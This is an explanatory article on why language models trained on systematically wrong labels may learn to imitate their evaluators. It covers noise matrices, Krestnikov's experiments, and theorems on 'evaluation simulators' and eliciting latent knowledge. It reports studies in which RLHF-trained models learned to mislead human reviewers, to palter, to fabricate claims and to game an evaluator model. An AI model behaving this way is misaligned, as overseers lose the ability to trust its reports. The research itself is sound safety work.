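# Training language models to track truth when their training labels are systematically wrong

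## What is the difference between tracking truth and imitating the labels?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches them. Many of these examples are labels supplied by someone or something else, such as an annotator's verdict, a rater's preference, or another model's output. From these labels, a model can learn to say what is true, or it can learn to say what the labeler would say. Both lead to the same answers when the labeler is right, but to different answers when the labeler is wrong. The difference is especially likely to appear when the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern, because the model can learn that pattern.

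Language models are trained in stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which takes a great deal of computing power (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and then train the language model against its scores. In mathematics and code, a computer can often check the result,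 so developers can reward correctness directly, but many of the questions people care about have no such check.

A label is any answer or rating supplied for training, and the labeler is its source, such as a person, a group, a document, or a weaker model.

### A reviewer with a blind spot

Suppose a developer wants a model that sorts code snippets into correct and faulty, and hires a reviewer to label 1,000 of them. The reviewer gets 900 right. The other 100 all contain the same subtle fault (say, returning the wrong result when the input list is empty), and the reviewer marks them all as correct.

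This is a systematic error, meaning a wrong label that follows a regular pattern, so that someone who knows the pattern can predict it from the question. A model with enough data can learn the pattern too. If it reproduces the pattern, it is imitating the labeler, errors included, and it scores 100% against the reviewer's labels and 90% against the truth. A truth-tracking model gives the answer best supported by what it knows, even where the labeler is wrong. It recognizes the fault and reports it, so it scores 90% against the labels and 100% against the truth. The 100 snippets on which the two models differ form the disagreement set, and measuring agreement with the labels ranks the models in the wrong order.

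A different reviewer might also get 100 labels wrong, but through slips of attention unrelated to what is in the snippet. These errors are random, so nobody can predict them from the question. A model can still memorize them, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that a network trained for long enough does fit wrong labels. But memorizing the slips doesn't help the model predict which new snippets the reviewer will get wrong. On the next 1,000 snippets, the best available prediction of the reviewer's label is the true answer, which will match about 900 times. A developer who rewards agreement on fresh labels is therefore still rewarding truth when the errors are random, but when they are systematic the developer also rewards the mistakes, to an extent that depends on how regular they are.

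### How labels come to be wrong in a regular way

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large body of text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and where many writers share a misconception, the error in the text is systematic. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if fitting the text better includes fitting its errors better.

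The 58% partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since for over half of them Lin and colleagues had discarded candidates that the same GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. The result is also old. Kalai and colleagues cite several later results in which training on ratings from people or other models reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters who are better informed than the average web page can evidently reduce the errors a model learns from web text.

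They bring errors of their own, though, and a model can learn to exploit those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to write programs and another to answer questions about long passages. They first found that hurried people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, whose full check averaged 34 tests per problem. After this training, student programmers with ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's output, while the share of correct programs barely moved. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved the wrong program 18.3 points more often. For question answering, with three minutes per question, one version of the training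 raised the same kind of false approval from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained programming model had learned, for example, to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the reviewers wrote.

The models had only seven billion weights and the time limits were deliberately tight, so the exact figures may not carry over. Other experiments had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on ratings raised the share of responses with a perfect score to above 80%, and in a marketplace setting it also increased the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the model is rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the model went from about one fabricated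 claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

In the code example, the problem can grow beyond the 100 bad labels if the developer trains a code-writing model on this reviewer's approvals. That model isn't penalized for empty-list bugs, so training can favor any shortcut that causes them. The share of snippets with the bug can then rise well past 10%.

The usual quality check, which measures a reward model's agreement with human preferences held back from training, won't catch it either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if the held-back preferences come from the same raters, the test can't detect a bias they share. The paper is about raters under sustained strain, and nobody has yet measured how that strain affects finished models, but the argument holds for any shared bias. For example, if the same reviewer labels another 1,000 snippets, the imitator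 will score 100% again.

Models now do a growing share of the labeling, partly because correct labels are hard to get. Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, in *Generalizing Trust*, give the lack of accessible true labels in high-stakes fields as a reason to study weak-to-strong training, which means training a more capable model on the labels of a less capable one. The weaker model's errors are likely to be at least partly systematic, since it will tend to fail on the same kinds of question. A model can also learn to exploit such failures during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model according to how an evaluator model answers questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but when training continued far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving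 the evaluator correct answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A small collection of examples with labels known to be correct is called a trusted set.

Finally, someone may mislabel data on purpose. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, lists data poisoning by adversaries as a source of bad labels, along with automatic labeling and labeling by non-experts. An attacker has good reason to prefer systematic errors, because random wrong labels would only make the code checker a little worse, while mislabeling every snippet with one particular security hole would teach the checker to let that hole through.

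All of these labelers are low-trust sources on the questions they get wrong, meaning that their statements there are weak evidence of what is true. The code reviewer is a good source on 900 snippets out of 1,000 and a worthless one on the rest, so an overall reliability score of 90% is inaccurate for both groups. A trusted source is one whose statements are reliably true on the questions at issue. In the programming experiment of Wen and colleagues, the trusted source is the full test suite. A trusted source can also be hypothetical, such as a reviewer with unlimited time and the right tools, as long as it is clear what kind of answer that reviewer would give.

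### True answers and honest answers

Whether a model tracks truth depends on what counts as true. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within a tradition ("Libras have friendly personalities") is false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. Truthfulness can be checked by comparing the system's statements with the world, but checking honesty requires looking inside the system.

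Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into formal definitions. Take a question about some variable $Y$, such as whether a snippet is faulty. The answer $y$ is truthful if and only if $Y = y$. For honesty, let $o$ be everything the model observes and let $\Pr_A$ be the probabilities given by the model's own picture of the world. The answer $y$ is honest if and only if

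$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer is the model's best guess. "Belief" here means only these probabilities, and Friedl and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems have minds. They also assume that the model and the people who question it share the same set of variables. This is a real simplification, because a system that represents the world very differently might have no variable that corresponds to the question.

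Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who has to call offside on the word of linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who follows them on a call they get wrong is honest but mistaken, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but falsely believes that someone has bribed them. This referee honestly overrules a correct report and makes a bad call, and here the error comes from the referee's own false belief. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system with neither problem, meaning one that is sufficiently capable and whose observations are enough to identify the right answer, is truthful exactly when it is honest.

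Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, partly because it doesn't require settling what it means for a system to believe something. Their other reason is a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a falsehood, a system that is only required to be honest can come to believe the falsehood and then state it without breaking the rule. Friedl and colleagues reply in effect that truthfulness may be too much to ask, since no system knows everything, while even a system with limited knowledge can always be honest.

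A model tracks truth when it gives the best-supported answer, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. A model that has adopted the reviewer's view of empty lists, although the rest of what it has learned about programming implies that the code is broken, is not tracking truth, even if it reports what it believes. The more common worry is that a model will report a wrong answer while still believing the right one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found such a case in models that state the wrong answers they were fine-tuned on while their multiple-choice probabilities still favor the true ones.

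### Two models that fit the same labels

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the problem as a contrast between two models that training might produce. In his example, a system watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People watch what actually happened and supply the training answers. Christiano's intended model has a picture of the world and answers questions by translating between that picture and ordinary language. The instrumental model has much the same picture, but the picture includes the people who write the training answers, and the model answers by predicting what they would write. If the picture implies that someone will blackmail Alice in a way the labelers would never notice, the intended model reports the blackmail and the instrumental model leaves it out.

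Answering a question is a different policy from saying what a person would say, because, as everyone accepts, people can be mistaken or manipulated. This distinction does not require a precise general definition of answering honestly, which Christiano grants nobody has. It also answers the objection that there is no "real" answer for the intended model to give because people set up the exercise and any standard of correctness is theirs. The code example is an easy case because the program either handles an empty list or does not.

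Training to match the labels does not by itself favor the intended model. In the example of the 1,000 snippets, if the developer keeps the 100 with the subtle fault, the instrumental model scores 1,000 and the intended model 900, so any training method that only raises agreement with the labels pushes toward the instrumental model. If the developer leaves those 100 out, every remaining label is correct and both models score 900 out of 900. Cleaning the labels therefore removes the push toward the instrumental model but does not create one toward the intended model.

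Christiano suspects that the instrumental model may also be easier to learn. The intended model has to store many rules for translating its picture of the world into language. The instrumental model's picture already includes language users, so it only needs a pointer to what they put into the training set. Christiano illustrates the difference with invented figures of 10,000 bits for the translation and 1,000 for the pointer, on top of a trillion bits for the picture that both models share. It is uncertain whether real training favors the model that takes fewer bits to describe, but if it does, it could produce the instrumental model even when both fit the data equally well.

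Friedl and colleagues use an example very close to the code reviewer, in which a human engineer labels every training snippet correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder ones. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge correct, and they prove that flawless training labels are not enough to rule one out.

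## Why do systematic errors do more damage than random ones?

Random errors in the training labels mostly cancel out over many examples, so the main remedy is more data. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a model trained on more data only learns them more thoroughly.

### What a model learns from noisy labels

Suppose each question has one true answer out of several possible ones, called classes, and the labeler sometimes records the wrong class. Let $T[i,j]$ be the probability that the labeler records class $j$ when the true class is $i$. These probabilities form a table called the noise matrix, with one row for each true class, and each row adds up to 1. Standard training penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the recorded label, so with enough data the model's output approaches the frequencies of the recorded labels:

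$$\tilde P(j \mid x) \;=\; \sum_i T[i,j]\, P(i \mid x)$$

Here $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that the true class is $i$ given the question $x$, and $\tilde P(j \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to label $j$.

When the true class is clear, only one row of the matrix matters. For example, if a labeler records a handwritten 1 as "1" 80% of the time and as "7" 20% of the time, the model learns to give about 80% probability to "1" and 20% to "7", so its top answer is correct. The top answer stays correct as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong label, even if most labels are wrong. With ten digits, a labeler who is right 19% of the time and picks each of the nine wrong digits 9% of the time still teaches the model to rank the right digit first.

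The error hasn't gone away, though. If the developer always takes the model's top answer, the 20% on "7" never affects the output. But if the model samples from its probabilities, as language models often do, it will call one in five of these digits a 7.

The model's top answer is also less reliable when the question is hard and labelers make some errors more often than others. Suppose a code reviewer misses 30% of faulty snippets but never rejects a good one. A snippet with a 60% chance of being faulty will get the label "faulty" only $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time, so the model's top answer becomes "correct". A developer who has estimated the matrix of labeling error rates, $T$, from trusted examples can reverse this distortion.

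No single matrix can describe the reviewer who misses every empty-list fault, because the matrix assumes that the chance of an error is the same for all questions with the same true class. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 snippets are faulty, and the reviewer labels 300 of them correctly every time but always mislabels the 100 that fail on empty lists. A single matrix would average these into a 75% chance of a right label for every faulty snippet. An accurate description needs a matrix $T_x$ that changes with the question. For empty-list snippets, the "faulty" row of $T_x$ has 0 for "faulty" and 1 for "correct", so the formula yields a model that assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer.

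### The reviewer's errors in bits

If a model gives probability $p$ to the label the labeler recorded, the training penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The penalty is 0 when $p = 1$, 1 bit when $p = 1/2$, and larger when $p$ is smaller.

Take a truthful model that gives 90% to the true answer on every snippet. On the 900 snippets where the reviewer agrees, it incurs 0.152 bits each, and on the 100 where the reviewer is wrong, 3.322 bits each. The average is

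$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits per label.}$$

Greater confidence would make this worse. At 99%, the average rises to 0.677 bits, because each disagreement then costs 6.6 bits.

This calculation depends only on how many labels are wrong, so the truthful model's penalty is the same for random and systematic errors. But the kind of error affects how well an imitator can do. If the errors are random, nothing in a snippet reveals whether its label is wrong, so no model can average below 0.469 bits per fresh label. A model could memorize which 100 of the 1,000 training labels are wrong, but storing that list takes about 464 bits, nearly as many as the 469 it saves.

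If the errors are systematic, the imitator can predict every label with certainty and incur no penalty. Compared with the best truthful model, it saves 469 bits over 1,000 labels and 4,690 bits over 10,000, but it has to store the error rule once. A model that can report empty-list faults must already be able to recognize them, so the rule may be little more than an instruction to call them correct. If the rule took 50 bits, the saving would offset it after 107 labels, and a 1,000-bit rule would need about 2,130. More accurate labelers only delay this point. With systematic errors in 1% of labels, the best truthful model incurs a penalty of 0.081 bits per label, and the saving offsets the 1,000-bit rule after about 12,400 labels.

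The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total of storage and penalty. Ordinary training reduces the penalty directly but has no explicit term for storage.

### The argument over human raters

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, partly because human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human ratings also predicts these errors, so it correctly expects high ratings for outputs that exploit them. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that learned the ratings perfectly and maximized them would be lethal. In the bits calculation, "compactly describable" means that the error rule takes few bits to store, and "predictable" means that storing it lowers the penalty.

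In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist finds the argument philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learned well from extremely noisy labels. The optimist asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make the system perform slightly worse.

In image-recognition experiments for *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added a growing number of images with random labels. On handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit were correct, and about 10 named each of the nine wrong digits. A convolutional network (a standard design for images) still reached 91% accuracy, although the simplest network they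 tried fell to 40%. Large networks also kept much of their accuracy on two harder datasets, one with ten random labels per clean one and the other with five.

The network needed more clean labels as the proportion of random ones grew. With 10 random labels per clean one, it needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50 random labels per clean one, it needed 10,000, for a total of 510,000 examples including the random ones.

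Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how training averages over examples. Each example pushes the network's weights in some direction. The pushes from random labels nearly cancel, while those from correct labels, which are slightly more common, add up. If training averages over very many examples at once, $\alpha$ random labels per clean one change the penalty, up to a constant factor, to

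$$-\big\langle \log \hat y_{\text{true}} \big\rangle \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\langle \log \hat y_k \big\rangle$$

where $m$ is the number of classes, $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and the angle brackets mean an average over examples. The first term is smallest when the network is certain of the true class, and the second when it spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. Random noise therefore lowers the network's confidence without favoring any particular wrong answer.

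The case for optimism rests mostly on another experiment in the same paper. Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels for each clean one and made some wrong digits more common than others, including the ones a network was most likely to confuse with the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

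Pessimists can reasonably reply that in these experiments, the correct label was never less common than any wrong one, and the chance of a given error depended on the digit, not the particular image. Under these conditions, the noise matrix predicts that the correct label will remain the network's top answer. Yudkowsky's claim is about questions where people's most likely label is wrong. For those questions, the same formula predicts that the network will learn the wrong label. Rolnick and colleagues did not test such a case, and they limited their claim to non-adversarial noise.

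Mistakes that labelers made often, but less than half the time, did little harm to accuracy, even though they were regular and easy to describe. Accuracy counts only the top answer, so a network that gives 20% probability to "7" on pictures of a 1 can learn the error quite precisely without lowering its score. The experiments are therefore good evidence that networks can still choose the right answer when errors are in the minority on every question, but they provide very little evidence about errors that are in the majority on some questions.

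They also don't show that human ratings contain many errors of that second sort. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written exchange between two people, discusses this point. One asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, rather than just losing some value where it is off. The other replies that human ratings are very wrong in some regions, and that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests ratings that are nearly right everywhere, which would be acceptable. As an example, the second participant recalls a theme park where waiting in line took up 95% of the time but makes up about 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterward will predictably understate the waiting.

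Errors like this do limited harm when people only consult the ratings. The conclusion that they would be lethal also depends on the claim that a very capable system would seek out the cases where the ratings are most wrong. Experiments on fixed labels cannot test that claim.

### An experiment with contradictory answers

In the code example, the labels on empty-list snippets all agree. It is less obvious what a network will learn when the right answer and a wrong one appear equally often in the data. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The main experiments used four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, so they had no outside knowledge of mathematics.

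The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random condition, each incorrect solution had its own randomly chosen mistake. In the coherent condition, all the mistakes for a given type of problem came from one false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. The two conditions had the same frequency, format and subject.

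To measure preference, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

$$\text{share} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. The table gives Krestnikov's results and pair accuracy, a more common measure that compares the correct solution with a single incorrect one.

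| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, one coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model modestly favored the truth over random errors. Krestnikov got almost the same figure, 59.4%, on a second set of problems. Small models spread probability over incorrect solutions that never appeared in their training text, so their low shares are not evidence that they favored falsehood. In a related test with no false answers in the data, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at the largest size but only 64.1% at the smallest.

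The correct solution had no advantage over one coherent false rule at any size. Its shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were on average a little shorter, and shorter text gets more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The result also held for ordinary text. In Wikipedia paragraphs where every "France" had been replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", models preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

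When the two answers were not equally common, the models preferred the more common one. When a coherent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and this rose to 90% when the rule produced 80% of them. Random errors misled the models much less. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies.

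### Why pair accuracy looked so good

Pair accuracy overstates a model's preference for truth when errors are random, because the probability of error is split among many wrong answers. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in Krestnikov's data, and the model only copies the frequencies in its training data. It gives 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, although the model has no preference between truth and error. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, while the correct answer's share of the probability was 9.0 points above. Pair accuracy is a fair measure when errors follow a coherent rule, because each problem then has only one wrong answer.

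This splitting is a flaw in a measure of preference, but it also partly explains why random errors do less damage in practice. A model that always gives its most probable answer is more likely to be right when its errors are spread over many wrong answers, because each one is then less likely to be more probable than the correct answer. When Krestnikov had the largest models write out solutions this way, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained on errors that followed a coherent rule solved 35.5%.

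Krestnikov started from the minimum description length idea, under which a false rule system that takes more bits to store should lose a larger share of probability to the truth. Two experiments seemed to support this until Krestnikov measured that share.

In one experiment, each problem was randomly assigned one of several simple false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% and the share fell to 38.7%. An earlier version of the paper used the jump in pair accuracy as its main evidence for the compression explanation, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument.

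The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that added an offset from a stored table, so a longer table made the rule longer. At 86 million parameters, lengthening the table from one entry to 64 raised the correct answer's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov counted only the false answer that was in the data. The share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when the count included every false answer the table could have produced. The models hadn't fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several false answers, and leaving some of those out inflated the correct answer's share in the first measure.

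The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding, because it is a single consistent false rule and the correct answer still beat it at every size. It corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that should matter.

### What happens when the model can predict the error

The bits calculation has two parts, the bits saved on each label and the bits needed to store the rule. Krestnikov found no sign of an effect from storage, so the remaining question is whether the saving makes models favor a false answer more when they can predict it. The learnable-selector test examined this in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The selector determined which of about 17 possible wrong answers appeared with a problem. Krestnikov scored every selector condition against the same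 full list of wrong answers, so the number of alternatives could no longer distort the comparison.

When the wrong answer was selected at random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. The share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the selection depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a rule the models could learn. Rules based on the sum of two or three digits were harder to learn and gave shares of 48% to 49%. A rule that used every number in the problem was also exact, but no model learned it, and the share was 53% to 56%, about the same as with random selection.

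An error can therefore follow a strict rule and still act as random noise on a model that can't work out the rule. Errors that are harmless noise to one model may then become systematic for a more capable one. Krestnikov's largest models showed no sign of this with the hardest selector, but they were at most seven times the size of the smallest models in that test.

A share below 50% might mean that the model had moved toward the false answers, or only that it had become less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell which. At 474 million parameters, the model still gave the correct answer 65.1% of the combined probability of that answer and the particular false answer in the data. All of these experiments with selectors used a single family of formal mathematics problems.

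In one respect, learning the truth was easier in the experiments than in the code reviewer's case, because every problem came with a correct solution, while nobody ever labels an empty-list snippet correctly. In another respect it was harder, because a model that has already read a lot of code has evidence about empty lists that doesn't come from the reviewer.

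## When can truth be separated from imitation?

A model may have good evidence that its labeler is wrong, but this helps the developer only if training leads the model to use that evidence in its answers. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about when training on an evaluator's feedback can fail to do this. The theorems make precise part of a question that Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which was how to train a system to report its latent knowledge of things its developers can't see.

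### What the evaluator can and cannot observe

Friedl and colleagues describe the world as a set of variables, with arrows showing which influence which. A variable is observable for a person or system if they have direct access to it when they make a decision, and latent otherwise. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846.

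Two parties can observe the same things and still differ in what they can infer. Suppose a drone streams its camera images and laser range readings to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone's software may estimate the shape of an object ahead much better than the operator can.

In the code example, the model and the reviewer both see the snippet, but the reviewer can't directly observe whether it is faulty ($Y$). The reviewer reaches a verdict ($E$) from what they can see, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The reward can't depend directly on $Y$ because nobody involved in training has direct access to it.

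An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected reward in every situation, including after the environment changes. For example, suppose a weather system is rewarded for being right about the actual weather, and it learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If it is robustly capable, it stops repeating the gauge and estimates the wind from other readings. Richens and Everitt, from the same team, had already proved that an agent close to this ideal must have an accurate model of cause and effect in its environment. In the code example, that environment includes the reviewer.

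### If the training labels contain learnable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues say that an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in training, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth, given everything the agent observes. For an empty-list snippet, the best guess about the verdict is "correct" and the one about the truth is "faulty".

Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. The proof is short. The expected reward for giving answer $a$ after observing $o$ is

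$$\Pr(E = a \mid o),$$

so the best answer is always the most probable verdict. Somewhere in training, the most probable verdict is not the most probable truth. An agent that reports the truth there gives up some reward, so it isn't robustly capable. On an empty-list snippet, the honest answer earns 0 and the reviewer's answer earns 1.

The definition also covers mistakes that look random. The reviewer who misses 30% of faults at random makes a learnable mistake on the earlier snippet, which has a 60% chance of being faulty, because the reviewer is more likely to call it correct. On a snippet that is certainly faulty, the reviewer's most likely verdict is still "faulty", so the simulator and the honest agent agree.

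The theorem applies to agents that earn the maximum reward, and real training stops short of that. It also assumes that the answer affects only the reward, which isn't true of a model whose answers change what the evaluator sees later. The main practical lesson is that getting better at the training task can't be relied on to fix the problem, because the best possible performance on that task is imitation.

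### If the training labels are perfect

The second theorem is about an evaluator, here the code reviewer, who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent could aim to match either the truth or the reviewer's verdict. As with the intended and instrumental models, agents with either goal give the same answers in training and differ only on new code with faults too subtle for the reviewer to catch. On that code, an agent that aims to match the verdict will still be competent, but at predicting the reviewer.

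Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator even when every training label is correct. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce any of these agents, so the theorem doesn't show that the simulator is likely.

Christiano and colleagues had made the same point informally about a system that guards a diamond. People can train it only on scenes they can judge with confidence, so the training data leaves out any camera tampering they can't detect.

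### Which premises real methods break

One premise is that training depends only on the model's behavior. This does not hold for methods that read the model's internal activity or penalize the way it arrives at its answers. For example, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing slow computation. A model that has already worked out what is happening might translate this into words faster than it could simulate a person's reasoning. But for a complicated enough model, the translation could take longer, because the work of simulating a person does not grow with the size of the model.

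They also considered asking many related questions and penalizing contradictions. A simulator could avoid the penalty by giving answers that look consistent to a person. They suspected that a strategy like this always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they called their argument far from watertight.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest in which other people proposed ways to favor the honest system. Its *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals that looks for a hidden simulator by testing whether the system helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. These proposals fail if the simulator is scrambled so thoroughly that it doesn't help with those tasks but still gives the human answer to the questions it was trained on.

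These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

The indifference premise is weaker than it looks, because actual training starts from a particular base model and changes it gradually, so it very probably favors some solutions over others. Developers don't know which ones. Since indifference is partly a matter of what developers know, experiments on how models generalize can undermine the premise without any change to the training method.

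The third premise, that the model and the evaluator share the same concepts, makes the developer's task easier, so dropping it doesn't help any training method. An honest answer can still exist when their concepts differ. For example, if a model represents a vault only by what is at each point in space, "Is the diamond in the vault?" is a simple function of the model's variables. If no such function exists, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues leave open the case where concepts differ.

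The theorems also assume that the evaluator is the only source of feedback. Adding a better source changes the reward, which is the most direct way to separate truth from imitation.

### A trusted set

If a trusted set includes questions from the disagreement set, honest and imitating models score differently on it. In a random sample of 100 of the reviewer's snippets, about ten will fail on empty lists, and the imitator will get all of them wrong.

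The developer can't just add these examples to the training data. Ten accurate labels alongside the reviewer's 100 wrong ones would still leave 91% of empty-list snippets labeled "correct". The developer has to give the trusted labels more weight or use them to find and correct the reviewer's errors.

A trusted set fails if it leaves out the kind of question the labeler gets wrong. If only one snippet in 1,000 had the fault, a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) discusses a related method that uses anchor points, which are questions whose true class is certain. The labeler's error rate can be measured directly on these questions, but the result applies to other questions only if the labeler errs equally often on them. Anchor points drawn from the 300 faults that the reviewer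 always catches would make the reviewer look perfect.

The trusted source can also be wrong. If an expert misses the same fault as the reviewer, the expert's labels also reward missing it, and the theorems then apply to the expert rather than to the reviewer.

### Two reviewers with different blind spots

Suppose a second reviewer, B, labels the same code snippets as the first, A. A misses bugs involving empty lists, B misses those involving time zones, and both miss those involving very large numbers. Neither rejects good code.

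| Kind of snippet | Number | Truth | Label from A | Label from B | The two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | Some correct, some faulty | Right | Right | Agree |
| Fails on empty lists | 100 | Faulty | "Correct" | "Faulty" | Disagree |
| Fails across time zones | 60 | Faulty | "Faulty" | "Correct" | Disagree |
| Fails on very large numbers | 40 | Faulty | "Correct" | "Correct" | Agree |

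The reviewers disagree on 160 snippets, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. The developer needs a further assumption to tell which one. If neither reviewer ever rejects good code, every snippet that either one calls faulty is faulty. If at least one reviewer is also right about each snippet, the snippets that both call correct are correct. With both assumptions, the developer can recover the truth for the first three kinds of snippet, even though A and B are each wrong about one of those kinds.

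The second assumption is false for the 40 snippets that fail on very large numbers, but this can't be learned from the labels. If those snippets were in fact fine, A and B would still call them correct, and all 2,000 labels would be the same. Any method that relies on the labels alone must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Labeling more snippets doesn't help, because the new labels would also be identical in the two cases. A third reviewer who catches the fault would turn the agreement into a disagreement, but one who also misses it would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

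*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same asymmetry to check judges without an answer key. Two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, but complete agreement rules out nothing. In one example, human graders and GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of model responses. The humans called ten pairs ties and GPT-4 called three. Corrada-Emmanuel showed from totals like these alone that at least one of the two judges must be below about 46% accuracy on some type of answer.

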